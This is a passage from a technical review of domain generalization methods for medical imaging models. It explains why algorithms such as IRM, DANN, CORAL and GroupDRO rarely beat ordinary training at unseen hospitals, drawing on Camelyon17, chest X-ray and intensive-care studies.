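A probe can score well even when the model has kept only the information it needs for diagnosis. Suppose a model's only feature is a perfect diagnosis of pneumonia. With Zech and colleagues' prevalences and equal numbers of films from each hospital, a probe could predict Mount Sinai for every film with pneumonia and NIH for every other film. It would be right for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 98.8% of the NIH films, or 66.5% overall, because pneumonia is more common at Mount Sinai. Training separate probes for sick and healthy patients solves this problem, and both would score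 50% here. Separate probes can also detect information that a single probe misses, such as the film marker in the earlier example, which identifies the hospital only among patients with the same diagnosis.

The probe's training and test films should also come from different patients, or it can name the hospital by recognizing the patient.

### Why a defeated adversary proves little

DANN trains its featurizer to defeat an adversary, a classifier that predicts the hospital from the features. The features may still contain hospital information even if the adversary does no better than guessing at the end of training. Every update to the featurizer is designed to make that particular adversary fail, and the adversary may not have adapted to the latest features. A new classifier trained on the frozen features may find information the adversary missed, because the features no longer change while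 it learns.

The adversary may also be too simple to detect the hospital information. Suppose two features are each present on half of the films at both hospitals. Every film from hospital A has both or neither, and every film from hospital B has exactly one. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, would give every film a 50% chance of coming from A. A classifier that checks whether the two features match would identify the hospital correctly every time.

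An adversary that scores far below chance is no better evidence that hospital information has been removed. Gradient reversal trains the featurizer to raise the adversary's loss, and confident wrong answers raise that loss more than guesses do. If the adversary names the wrong one of two hospitals for 80% of films, reversing its answers would identify the right hospital for 80%.

A fresh probe avoids the first and last of these problems, and if it succeeds on new patients, the model certainly contains hospital information. If it fails, it may just be too simple, and another kind of classifier might find the information. Galstyan and colleagues deliberately used linear probes because the models' final classifiers were also linear, so their measure ignores any hospital information that the final classifier could not decode.

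### Camelyon17, a tumour test with a held-out hospital

The main medical dataset in this research is Camelyon17, which contains microscope slides of lymph nodes from patients with breast cancer. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) adapted it for a benchmark of ten datasets whose test data differ from their training data in realistic ways. The adapted version has 455,954 small square patches cut from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The task is to predict whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour. Much of the difference between the hospitals comes from variation in the colour of the dyes used to stain the tissue.

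Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies the data for choosing settings and when to stop training, and a fifth supplies the test data. Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. They also balanced every part of the data so that half of the patches contain tumour, so prevalence does not differ between the parts and guessing scores 50%.

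They trained each algorithm with ten random seeds. These are the mean accuracies in the 2021 version of the paper, with standard deviations:

| Method | New patches, training hospitals | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.2 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 3.1 | 70.3 ± 6.4 |
| GroupDRO | 93.7 ± 5.2 | 85.5 ± 2.2 | 68.4 ± 7.3 |
| IRM | 91.6 ± 7.7 | 86.2 ± 1.4 | 64.2 ± 8.1 |
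| CORAL | 95.4 ± 3.6 | 86.2 ± 1.4 | 59.5 ± 7.7 |

Ordinary training scored lowest at the validation hospital and highest at the test hospital. CORAL tied with IRM for the highest score at the validation hospital but scored lowest at the test hospital.

Ordinary training has a standard deviation of 6.4 points across random seeds at the test hospital, so two runs that differ only in their seed typically differ by about 7 points. Ten seeds are enough to show that CORAL did worse than ordinary training there, with a 95% interval for the difference of about 4 to 17 points. The intervals for IRM and GroupDRO include zero. None of these intervals include variation from the search for settings, because all ten runs of each method used the same settings.

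CORAL's large loss is hard to attribute to its penalty. The search chose the smallest available penalty weight for both CORAL and IRM, and a penalty that weak should not change a model much. On a different WILDS dataset, Koh and colleagues traced the gains of CORAL and IRM to how their code sampled the domains. Sampling may have contributed here too.

The test hospital's patches are not unusually hard to classify. When Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training data, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9% with ordinary training. Some models also do well there without training on any of its slides. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compares many kinds of network on this dataset and finds that those with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals score anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the test hospital. The spread remains after averaging ten runs of each network,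 so random seeds don't fully explain it. Koh and colleagues conclude that good models exist but that nobody can reliably identify them using data from the training and validation hospitals.

Published scores have since risen a great deal. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, a web page that lists scores by method, has a top entry of 95.4% from July 2024, for a vision transformer pretrained without labels. Ordinary training with data augmentation designed for the task is about 3 points lower, at 92.1%. These scores are not directly comparable with Koh and colleagues' results, because the rules of Koh and colleagues' main leaderboard forbid both pretraining and changes to the colours of the training images. Wizwand's *Classification on Camelyon17 (test)* also has an entry from July 2023 that gives ordinary training and IRM the same score, 90.2%. If that figure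 is right, ordinary training gained 20 points from changes unrelated to an invariance penalty. Oracle selection could explain part of that gain, so the listing is weak evidence of how well ordinary training performs.

### Four sources of error

A test score of 70% doesn't indicate what went wrong. The features may no longer distinguish tumour from healthy tissue at the new hospital, or they may do so perfectly well while the final classifier uses them badly. Galstyan and colleagues separate such cases by keeping the features fixed and replacing the final classifier. They measure four error rates:

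- *e*′<sub>0</sub> is the model's error at the training hospitals.
- *e*′<sub>1</sub> is the error at the unseen hospital with a new classifier fitted to that hospital's own labelled cases.
- *e*′<sub>2</sub> is the error at the unseen hospital with one new classifier fitted to labelled cases from all the hospitals, including the unseen one.
- *e*′<sub>3</sub> is the error at the unseen hospital with the model's original classifier, which is the usual test error.

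The test error is then the sum of the first error rate and the three increases that follow:

$$e'_3=\underbrace{e'_0}_{\text{underfitting}}+\underbrace{(e'_1-e'_0)}_{\text{inseparability}}+\underbrace{(e'_2-e'_1)}_{\text{misalignment}}+\underbrace{(e'_3-e'_2)}_{\text{classifier non-invariance}}$$

Underfitting means the model has not learned the training data, perhaps because its penalty is too strong. Inseparability means the features mix up sick and healthy patients at the unseen hospital so badly that even a classifier made for that hospital can't separate them. Misalignment means a classifier made for the unseen hospital works there, but no single classifier suits both that hospital and the training hospitals. Classifier non-invariance means a classifier that suits all the hospitals exists, but training produced a different one.

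The film marker example shows why the distinction matters. A model that follows the marker is wrong about 90% of patients at hospital C, whether its features contain only the marker or the true sign of disease as well. But the error has different sources:

| Source of error at hospital C | Features contain only the marker | Features contain the marker and the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | 0.15 | 0.15 |
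| Inseparability | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Misalignment | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Classifier non-invariance | 0 | 0.65 |
| Test error | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Inseparability is negative because a classifier fitted to C would use the marker to predict health and have an error rate of only 10%, lower than the model's at A and B. If the features contain only the marker, a single classifier fitted to all three hospitals would still rely on it, so the developer needs new features. If the features also contain the sign, a classifier fitted the same way would use the sign instead and cut the error at C from 90% to 25%, which would mean that most of the problem is in the last layer.

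Measuring three of the four error rates requires labelled cases from the unseen hospital, so a developer can only use the method to explain a failure afterwards, not to choose a model for a hospital without labelled data. The estimates are also imperfect because Galstyan and colleagues fitted the new classifiers by logistic regression, which does not always find the classifier with the fewest errors.

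Three probes measure hospital information. The first identifies the training domains, the second also includes an unseen domain, and the third repeats the second separately for each label. A model that makes no errors on the training domains will provably make none on the unseen domains if its features have the same distribution within each label across all domains. That condition includes the unseen hospital, where no training penalty can check it.

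### Invariant only where the penalty applies

Galstyan and colleagues compared ordinary training with CORAL, IRM, GroupDRO, DANN, spectral decoupling and an HSIC penalty. Spectral decoupling penalizes very confident predictions. The HSIC penalty discourages dependence between the features and the domain, as measured by the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).

Their version of Colored MNIST has five domains of about 1,200 images each: three for training, one for validation and one for testing. In each domain, every digit has its own randomly chosen colour. A network can therefore classify the training images by colour alone, but what it learns about colour doesn't help it identify digits in an unseen domain.

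The probes could not distinguish the training domains from one another under any of the algorithms, including ordinary training, but they easily identified the unseen domain. One likely reason is that when a network classifies its training images almost perfectly, it gives similar features to all images of the same digit, regardless of domain. If so, a penalty on differences between the training domains has almost nothing left to remove.

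The error on the unseen domain was usually above 80%. Underfitting and inseparability were close to zero, so a classifier fitted to that domain could still have used the features to tell the digits apart. Nearly all of the error came from misalignment and the final classifier. Less information about the unseen domain was associated with lower error here, with a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 between the probe's success and the test error.

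Of the six alternatives, only the HSIC penalty removed the domain information that ordinary training leaves at an unseen domain, and it did so only within a narrow range of weights. With a weight near 1, it made all the domains indistinguishable, including the unseen ones, and the test error fell to 9%, the same as the training error. With a weight of 0.1, the error stayed above 70% throughout training. With much larger weights, the features collapsed and the model could no longer fit the training data.

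### Less hospital information, worse features

On Camelyon17, by contrast, the probes distinguished the unseen hospital from the training hospitals about as well as they distinguished the training hospitals from one another, whichever algorithm was used. Hospital information missing for the training hospitals was therefore largely missing for the unseen hospital too, which is the goal of the invariance penalties. But the amount of hospital information did not correlate with the error at the unseen hospital.

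Among the models that did well, the largest source of error was inseparability, meaning that the features no longer fully separated tumour from healthy tissue at the unseen hospital. Even a classifier fitted to that hospital's own patches therefore made mistakes. This error varied a lot during training and between seeds. Galstyan and colleagues show three CORAL models that differ only in their seeds. All three contained less hospital information by the end of training, but none generalized better as a result.

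The timing suggests that the loss of hospital information and the damage to the features are connected. In the first few passes through the data, the hospitals were easy to tell apart, inseparability was fairly stable, and the final classifier was the largest source of error at the test hospital. Later in training, many of the methods, including ordinary training, made the hospitals harder to tell apart. Inseparability began to vary widely only after that. The paper's abstract states that invariance "degrades the quality of representations on unseen domains", but its discussion says the causal link is not clear. Longer training could cause both changes. A network that learns to use only what separates tumour from healthy tissue at three hospitals may discard hospital information along with features that would have been useful at a fourth.

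Galstyan and colleagues tested whether features full of hospital information could still work well. They took a network that had learned from ImageNet photographs without labels, by a method called BYOL, and trained only a final classifier on the Camelyon17 patches. The hospitals were easy to tell apart from these frozen features. The table gives the error rates:

| Method | Features | Error at validation hospital | Error at test hospital |
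|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Learned from the patches | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| Ordinary training | Frozen | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| Ordinary training, no weight decay | Frozen | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| Spectral decoupling | Frozen | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| GroupDRO | Frozen | 14.0% | 7.8% |
| IRM | Frozen | 14.7% | 8.1% |

Removing weight decay, the usual penalty on large network weights, helped ordinary training at least as much as any of the special methods did. IRM and GroupDRO made slightly more errors than ordinary training with the same weight decay.

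A model can therefore keep plenty of hospital information and still predict well at a new hospital. The experiment is weaker evidence that keeping the information helped, because the frozen network also had a different design (ResNet-50 instead of DenseNet-121) and was pretrained on a large collection of photographs. Either difference could account for much of the improvement. A better test would start both versions from the same pretrained network and remove hospital information from only one.

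The frozen features also reversed which of the two hospitals was harder. Koh and colleagues had picked the test hospital because its slides looked unusual, and networks trained from scratch made far more errors there than at the validation hospital. Networks using the frozen features made fewer errors at the test hospital than at the validation hospital. How different a new hospital is from the training hospitals therefore depends partly on the network, so a developer can't judge it from the slides alone.

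Galstyan and colleagues also found essentially no correlation between accuracy at the validation hospital and accuracy at the test hospital on Camelyon17. On Colored MNIST, the correlation between validation and test accuracy ranged from 0.31 for DANN to 0.98 for the HSIC penalty. The Camelyon17 result agrees with the reversed ranking in Koh and colleagues' results. The findings about features therefore rest on two unseen hospitals that behave quite differently, each with only ten slides. If the researchers fitted and tested the new classifiers on patches from the same slides, they would also have underestimated inseparability, because neighbouring patches look alike.

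### Other medical images

Korevaar, Tennakoon and Bab-Hadiashar (2023) report in *Failure to Achieve Domain Invariance With Domain Generalization Algorithms* that domain generalization algorithms do not achieve domain invariance in medical imaging. This is compatible with the Colored MNIST result, where models were invariant on the training domains but not on unseen ones.

*Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues, 2023) compared 28 algorithms and found no method that suits every problem. It also found that careful experimental design and stain augmentation, which varies the colours of the training images, could be very effective. Its domains can differ by medical centre, scanner or dataset, so a method that works on a new scanner has not necessarily been tested on a new hospital's patients.

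Jahanifar and colleagues also distinguish several ways two sources can differ, and removing information about the source makes sense for only some of them. A model can safely ignore a difference in colour between two scanners. But if one hospital sees mostly early cancers and another mostly late ones, hiding the difference can remove a real sign of disease, as in the earlier example of mild and severe cases. And if two pathologists disagree about which cells are dividing, no change to the features can make one classifier agree with both.

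## Why is ordinary training so hard to beat?

The poor record of domain generalization algorithms has at least five possible explanations, none of which accounts for every result. Researchers have proved, for simplified data, that IRM and similar penalties can fail when there are too few training hospitals, and that matching features across hospitals causes errors when prevalence differs. They have measured how much the labels of different chest datasets disagree, but not how much of the performance gap at a new hospital comes from that disagreement. The other two explanations are still conjecture. One is that GroupDRO gives the most weight to the hospital with the noisiest labels, and the other is that pooling the data already weakens shortcuts that work at only one hospital.

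### Shortcuts that cancel out

The film marker example had a single shortcut, and some penalties could detect it because its reliability differed between hospitals. With several shortcuts, a network can combine them so that these differences cancel out.

Suppose the brightness of a film and the patient's height in the frame both differ between sick and healthy patients, for reasons unrelated to the disease. The table shows how far the sick patients' average lies above the midpoint between the sick and healthy averages. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the two measurements vary independently, and each has a standard deviation of 1. Half the patients at each hospital are sick.

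| Measurement | Training hospital A | Training hospital B | Held-out hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Height in the frame | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Sum of the two | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

A model that adds the two measurements is wrong for 14% of patients at both hospital A and hospital B. Its scores for sick patients have the same distribution at both hospitals, and so do its scores for healthy patients. The penalties of IRM, V-REx, CORAL and C-DANN are therefore zero for this model, although each would be above zero for a model that used either measurement alone. At hospital C, the model is wrong for 86% of patients.

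A third training hospital where both figures are 0.5 would expose this shortcut, because their sum would be only 1.0. No other weighting of the two measurements would work equally well at all three hospitals.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, some features have the same link with the disease at every hospital, and others have a link that varies. All of them follow normal distributions, and the recorded data are a linear mixture of them. With *E* training hospitals and *d<sub>e</sub>* unstable features, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only stable features if and only if:

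$$E > d_e$$

Unless there are more training hospitals than unstable features, some predictor that relies on unstable features satisfies IRM's requirement exactly and has a lower training error than the stable predictor, so IRM selects it. Each unstable feature gives the predictor another weight to adjust, and each hospital adds a condition that the weights have to meet. In this model, with 100 features, 10 of them stable, IRM would need at least 91 training hospitals. The earlier guarantee by Arjovsky and colleagues required slightly more, but their theorem left open whether fewer might be enough.

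The proof assumes unlimited data and equal prevalence at every hospital, both of which make IRM's task easier than it would be in practice.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove a result for nonlinear models, which include neural networks. They construct a predictor that uses only stable features on films like those in the training data, but uses every feature on unfamiliar films, as ordinary training would. Almost no training film is unfamiliar, so the predictor's IRM penalty is close to zero. At a hospital whose films differ enough from all the training films, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on nearly every patient. If the shortcuts are also reversed strongly enough there, it is almost always wrong. The result also holds for V-REx and RVP. The researchers prove that such a predictor exists, but not that training a real network would produce it.

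The theorem roughly fits the benchmarks. Colored MNIST has one shortcut and two training environments, and penalties can work there. The chest X-ray comparison by Zhang and colleagues had two training hospitals and probably many more than two shortcuts. In Zech and colleagues' study, many regions of an NIH film could each be used to identify its source. This suggests many shortcuts, although one difference in image processing could explain them all. Zhang and colleagues suggest that real shortcuts are subtler and more complex than the single ones they added to their data. But without a count of the shortcuts in a real dataset, nobody can check whether a shortage of hospitals explains the results.

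### When the penalty favours the marker

Having more hospitals than shortcuts may still not be enough, because IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, uses a weaker test than IRM. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) study data with one stable feature and one shortcut, like the sign and the film marker. They confirm that a strong IRMv1 penalty selects the sign at the reliabilities used earlier (75% for the sign, 90% and 80% for the marker).

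They then change the numbers. The sign is now right for 90% of patients everywhere, while the marker is right for 80% at A, 75% at B and 10% at C. The table gives each model's loss, which is 0.5 for a model that always guesses 50%. It also gives the model's confidence, converted from their scores into probabilities:

| Method | Confidence when sign and marker agree | Confidence in the sign when they disagree | Loss at A | Loss at B | Loss at C |
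|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.9% | 72.3% | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very strong penalty | 97.8% | 64.7% | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on the marker more than ordinary training does, and it has the highest loss at C. Increasing the penalty weight makes this worse.

This example shows the cancellation that IRMv1's single multiplier can miss. At A, when the sign and marker agree, they are right for 97.3% of patients, so the model is slightly too confident. When they disagree, the sign is right for 69.2%, so the model is too cautious. The two errors cancel in the gradient at A, and also at B. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether the rest of the objective would rule out such solutions, and this example proves that it doesn't always.

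Adding more training hospitals may not help. IRMv1 would choose the same model no matter how many were added, as long as the marker was right for more than 72% of patients at each one.

All three models make the same yes-or-no decisions, because they all follow the sign when it disagrees with the marker. Ordinary training and IRMv1 also rank patients in the same order, so both would have an AUROC of 0.83 at C, compared with 0.90 for the sign alone. A benchmark that reported only AUROC would show the two methods as tied, even though IRMv1's probabilities are much worse.

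The failure was milder when Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST with these reliabilities. Over 100 runs with random settings, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss, whereas IRMv1 did much better on the original Colored MNIST.

Small samples cause a different problem. Kamath and colleagues consider three training environments where the sign is right for 75% of patients and the marker is right for 90%, 80% and 70%, respectively. The strictest version of IRMv1, which allows no gradient at all, selects the sign. But when they change these rates by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might, it predicts 50% for everyone. A moderate penalty can work despite such noise, but the developer has to find the right weight. Zhang and colleagues mention both the counterexamples and IRM's need for data as possible reasons for its poor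 results, and say it is unclear how much each contributed.

### The cost of matching features when prevalence differs

If DANN or MMD fully matches the features of two hospitals, the model must call the same share of patients positive at both. When prevalence differs between the hospitals, the model must therefore misclassify some patients.

Let *π<sub>A</sub>* and *π<sub>B</sub>* be the prevalences at two hospitals, and *ε<sub>A</sub>* and *ε<sub>B</sub>* the model's error rates. Let *q* be the share of patients that the model calls positive at each hospital, using one fixed threshold. At A, the difference between *q* and *π<sub>A</sub>* equals the false positives minus the false negatives, as shares of all patients. The error rate is the false positives plus the false negatives, so it can't be smaller than that difference. The same is true at B, and therefore:

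$$\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B\ \ge\ |q-\pi_A|+|q-\pi_B|\ \ge\ |\pi_A-\pi_B|$$

In the intensive-care data used by Rockenschaub and colleagues, kidney injury occurred in 18.6% of stays in the Amsterdam database and 41.7% in MIMIC-IV. If a model made one prediction per stay using features matched across the two databases, its error rates on them would add up to at least 23.1 percentage points, however good its inputs. The study's models instead predicted every hour whether kidney injury would begin soon, and the minimum calculated from hourly rates would be different.

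In Zhang and colleagues' chest comparison, the prevalence of pneumonia was 7.37% in MIMIC-CXR and 2.45% in CheXpert, the two training datasets. Under perfect matching, a model's error rates on the two datasets must therefore add up to at least 4.92 points. A model that never diagnosed pneumonia would have error rates adding up to 9.82 points, so a perfectly matched model could remove at most about half of those errors. A weak model may make more errors than the minimum anyway, in which case the bound does not limit it.

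The bound applies to accuracy at a single threshold and doesn't limit AUROC directly. Suppose a model's scores have the same distribution in both intensive-care databases, spread evenly from 0 to 1. Patients with kidney injury have the top 18.6% of scores in Amsterdam and the top 41.7% in MIMIC-IV. AUROC is then 1 in each database, and a separate threshold for each would produce no errors. But with any single threshold, the error rates in the two databases add up to at least 23.1 percentage points.

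Matching can still lower AUROC indirectly. In that example, a score of 0.7 means a healthy patient in Amsterdam and a sick one in Boston. If instead neither sick patients' features nor healthy patients' features differ between hospitals, the hospital with more sick patients still has a different overall distribution of features. The network can then match the two hospitals only by making sick and healthy patients look the same, which reduces AUROC to 0.5. Partial matching would reduce it less.

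Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a more general theorem that also covers imperfect matching. Let *d<sub>Y</sub>* be the distance between the label distributions at two sites, and *d<sub>Z</sub>* the distance between the feature distributions. They use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If *d<sub>Y</sub>* is at least as large as *d<sub>Z</sub>*, then:

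$$\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d_Y-d_Z)^2$$

When the features match perfectly, this bound is never higher than the simple one. With the kidney injury rates, it gives a minimum of 2.3 points instead of 23.1. It is mainly useful for showing that, when prevalence differs, bringing the features closer together raises the minimum.

Zhao and colleagues also show that matching can fail when prevalence is equal. Suppose a measurement runs from −1 to 0 at one hospital, where patients above −0.5 are sick, and from 1 to 2 at another, where patients below 1.5 are sick. The rule "sick between −0.5 and 1.5" is right for every patient at both hospitals. A network could match the hospitals by shifting both ranges to run from 0 to 1. But sick patients would then be in the upper half at the first hospital and the lower half at the second, so any rule that worked perfectly at one would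 be wrong for every patient at the other.

Zhao and colleagues used DANN to adapt models between three collections of digits that differed in how often each digit appeared. Accuracy on the new collection rose quickly, then slowly fell while training accuracy kept improving. This fits the theorem, but they did not repeat the experiment with matched digit frequencies and everything else unchanged, so other effects of long training could explain the fall.

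Later work has proposed matching patients with the same label instead, as C-DANN does. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls matching without regard to label "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ, and *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) also treats it as error-prone.

Differences in prevalence between hospitals can explain only some of the benchmark results. The bound doesn't apply to GroupDRO, V-REx or MLDG, which don't match features, and it applies only loosely to CORAL, which doesn't match whole distributions. On Camelyon17, half of the patches contain tumour at every hospital, yet CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO did no better than ordinary training at the test hospital.

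### Labels that mean different things

If two hospitals would label the same film differently, no single model can match both labels. Suppose the hospitals have the same mix of films but would label 10% of them differently. A model without the hospital as an input gives each of those films one label, which is wrong for at least one hospital, so its error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 10 percentage points. An invariance penalty can't lower this minimum because changing the features doesn't change the hospitals' labels.

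Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, argue that inconsistent labelling is the main reason chest X-ray models transfer badly. They compared labels on NIH films that other teams had relabelled, measuring agreement on positive cases with the F1 score, which is 100% when two sets of labels match completely. For pneumonia, agreement with the original NIH labels was as low as 10%. Two of the relabelling efforts agreed better with each other on whether a film showed a lung opacity, scoring 73%. In one of those two efforts, the three readers disagreed about opacity on 10% of films.

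Cohen and colleagues also trained separate models on each dataset and tested them on the others. Models for an enlarged heart, edema and effusion transferred best, while those for infiltration, a vaguer term for a shadow in the lung, transferred worst. Over half of the findings transferred well and the rest gave very variable results, which they argue wouldn't be expected if the datasets differed only in how their images looked. This is suggestive, but a change of scanner could also affect some findings more than others, since a change in image processing can hide a faint nodule more easily than a large heart.

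In another experiment, they trained one network on five datasets with a separate final classifier for each dataset and label. They added a penalty that pulled the classifiers for the same label together, which resembles IRM's requirement that one classifier suit every hospital. The classifiers for mass, nodule, fibrosis, lung lesion and pleural thickening still didn't merge. Differences in labelling could cause this, but the network might also represent the same disease differently at each hospital, or the penalty might have been too weak.

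Cohen and colleagues measured large disagreements in labels, but they didn't separate the effect of labels from that of images. Having the same radiologists label films from every hospital and then repeating the transfer tests could do this. If labelling is the main cause, most of the performance gap between hospitals would disappear. That would also explain why ordinary training and its rivals tie, since there would be little else for the rivals to fix.

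Part of the gap to a model trained at the same site may therefore reflect local labelling habits, as with pneumonia at PadChest. Cohen and colleagues advise against fine-tuning on a hospital's own labels, since the model may only be adapting to local biases.

### GroupDRO and the noisiest hospital

GroupDRO gives the most weight to the hospital with the highest loss, but that loss may be high because the labels are wrong, not because the model has learned too little about that hospital's patients.

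Suppose a model finds the true diagnosis in 95% of patients at both hospitals A and B, but B records the wrong diagnosis for a random 20% of its patients. Measured against the recorded labels, the error rate is 5% at A and 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 23% at B. GroupDRO minimizes the larger of the two, so its objective would stay at 23% even if the error rate at A rose from 5% to 23%.

With unlimited data, GroupDRO's emphasis on hospital B might do little harm, because random labelling errors don't change which rule is best and the model could learn that rule from B alone. With limited data, GroupDRO would learn mostly from B's noisy labels and make poor use of the accurate ones. If B's errors follow a pattern, such as labelling every patient with a chest drain as having a collapsed lung, GroupDRO would give that pattern extra weight.

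This follows from GroupDRO's objective, but no direct evidence shows that it explains any of the hospital results. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Rockenschaub and colleagues varied the amount of label noise. GroupDRO was never significantly worse than ordinary training in the intensive-care comparison, so any such effect was probably small there. Researchers could test the idea by corrupting a known share of the labels at one training hospital and checking whether GroupDRO's performance drops more than ordinary training's.

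### What pooling may already do

Ordinary training may be hard to beat because pooling data from several hospitals already makes some shortcuts less useful. Suppose a marker is right for 90% of patients at one hospital and no better than a coin toss at the others. If the hospitals are of equal size, the marker is right for 70% of patients when two are pooled and 54% when ten are. If a true sign of disease is right for 75% of patients everywhere, ordinary training gives it more weight than the marker once there are two hospitals.

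A neural network can partly avoid this effect. If it recognizes films from the first hospital, it can use the marker on those films and ignore it on the rest. Pooling can also create a shortcut, as it did with the Mount Sinai and NIH films.

Rockenschaub and colleagues found that models trained on pooled databases often did about as well at a new hospital as the best model trained on a single database. They suggest that the lack of a gap in eICU is an extreme case of the same effect. These results are about accuracy and don't show that the pooled models stopped using particular shortcuts, since more data or more varied patients could produce the same improvement.

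If the idea is right, special algorithms can help only in limited circumstances. They can't distinguish stable features from shortcuts when there are few training hospitals. If the hospitals vary enough to cover most of the differences a model will encounter, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ordinary training or GroupDRO to do just as well as IRM. Rockenschaub and colleagues ask whether special algorithms help most at some number of hospitals in between, but four databases are too few to find out.

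### Is invariance enough?

Even an algorithm that found only stable features might not give the best predictions. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should use both stable and unstable information. Their task is segmentation (outlining an organ or tumour in a three-dimensional scan) rather than diagnosis.

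Diaz and colleagues distinguish stable inputs, which have the same relationship with the label everywhere, from unstable inputs, such as the raw brightness of a scan, whose relationship with the label changes between settings. Unstable inputs still add some useful information in every setting. Diaz and colleagues prove that the best predictor using only stable inputs performs equally well everywhere, but that in each setting the best predictor using both kinds performs better.

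The second part of the proof concerns a predictor designed for each setting. In the film marker example, someone who knew that the marker was usually wrong at hospital C could combine it with the sign and predict better than with the sign alone. A model trained at A and B can't learn this from its data, so the marker would make its predictions at C worse. The proof shows that ignoring unstable inputs loses accuracy, but not that a model trained elsewhere can avoid the loss. It also assumes that the setting affects only the unstable inputs, so it doesn't cover differences in prevalence.

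Diaz and colleagues' method, MaskGen, passes each scan through anatomix, a frozen network trained on synthetic scans to produce features that change little between scanners. A second network receives both these features and the original scan. During training, MaskGen randomly blanks out some of the inputs, so the second network can't rely on the scan alone. They prove that, under certain conditions, this forces the network to use the stable features. But the blanking doesn't limit how much the network relies on unstable features when it has both.

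MaskGen has no invariance penalty and needs no hospital labels. It minimizes an ordinary loss on pooled data, so it is closer to ordinary training with better inputs than to IRM or DANN.

Diaz and colleagues tested it on six datasets, using the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines and is 100 when they match exactly:

| Structure and change | Ordinary training | Best rival | MaskGen |
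|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 57.4 | 66.5 | 67.5 |
| Brain tumours, new type of MRI | 38.9 | 44.7 | 46.2 |
| Brain vessels, CT to MRI | 24.6 | 37.6 | 47.8 |
| Heart, milder to severe disease | 63.6 | 66.2 | 65.8 |
| Abdomen, new MRI phase | 25.3 | 50.3 | 46.0 |
| Prostate, new clinical sites | 83.0 | 84.1 | 84.7 |

MaskGen beat ordinary training on all six tests and scored highest on four. The largest gains came when the type of scan changed. On the prostate test, which is the closest to a held-out hospital, MaskGen beat ordinary training by 1.7 points and the best rival by 0.6. With standard errors of 0.5 to 0.7, the lead over the rival could easily be due to chance. When Diaz and colleagues trained on only five patients, the prostate gain was far larger, from 27.8 to 64.2. The frozen features may have helped there mainly by making up for the lack of training data.

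A model that used only the stable features scored 83.7 on the prostate validation scans, compared with 87.2 for the best version of MaskGen. But when another pretrained network, nnInteractive, replaced anatomix, the scores were 87.8 and 88.1. How much a model loses by discarding the original scan therefore depends on what the stable features already contain.

These results don't show how MaskGen compares with the algorithms in the hospital benchmarks, because Diaz and colleagues left out methods that need domain labels, such as IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO. Segmentation also offers different shortcuts from diagnosis. A metal token in the corner of a film can reveal that it came from a hospital with a high rate of pneumonia, but it doesn't show where the edge of the prostate is.

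## What helps at a new hospital more than changing the algorithm?

Pretraining and local data have produced larger gains at new hospitals than most changes of algorithm. In a brain-scan challenge, pretraining raised AUROC at Danish hospitals by up to 0.21, while the largest gain from any algorithm in Zhang and colleagues' chest benchmark was 0.038. A children's hospital in China needed fewer than 100 of its own patients to match a model trained on six intensive-care databases. These studies differ in tasks and data, so the numbers are only a rough guide to which change helps most. Adding training data from another hospital is less reliable and can make a model worse.

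### When a second hospital makes the model worse

Pooling seems fairly safe on intensive-care records, where Rockenschaub and colleagues' pooled models often matched the best single-database model at a new hospital.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, got worse results from pooling chest radiographs. They used the same four datasets, kind of network and eight yes-or-no labels as the earlier chest benchmark, and added a ninth label for any disease. For each label, they trained one model on radiographs from a single hospital and another on radiographs from that hospital and a second hospital. They tested both models on new patients from both hospitals and repeated the training with three seeds.

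They divided the test patients into four groups, the sick and the healthy at each hospital, and reported the lowest of the four accuracies, called worst-group accuracy. Adding training data from the second hospital lowered this figure in 43% of settings (47 of 108). The second hospital supplied test films as well as training films, so neither hospital was held out. That should have made it easier for the added data to help. The study doesn't show how pooling affects accuracy at a third hospital.

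Compton and colleagues blame differences in prevalence. These are the approximate numbers of films for pneumonia in two of the datasets, calculated from their sizes and prevalences:

| Dataset | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia | Without pneumonia, after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 16,600 | 226,400 | 226,400 |
| NIH | 1,500 | 111,500 | 20,200 |
| MIMIC-CXR's share | 92% | 67% | 92% |

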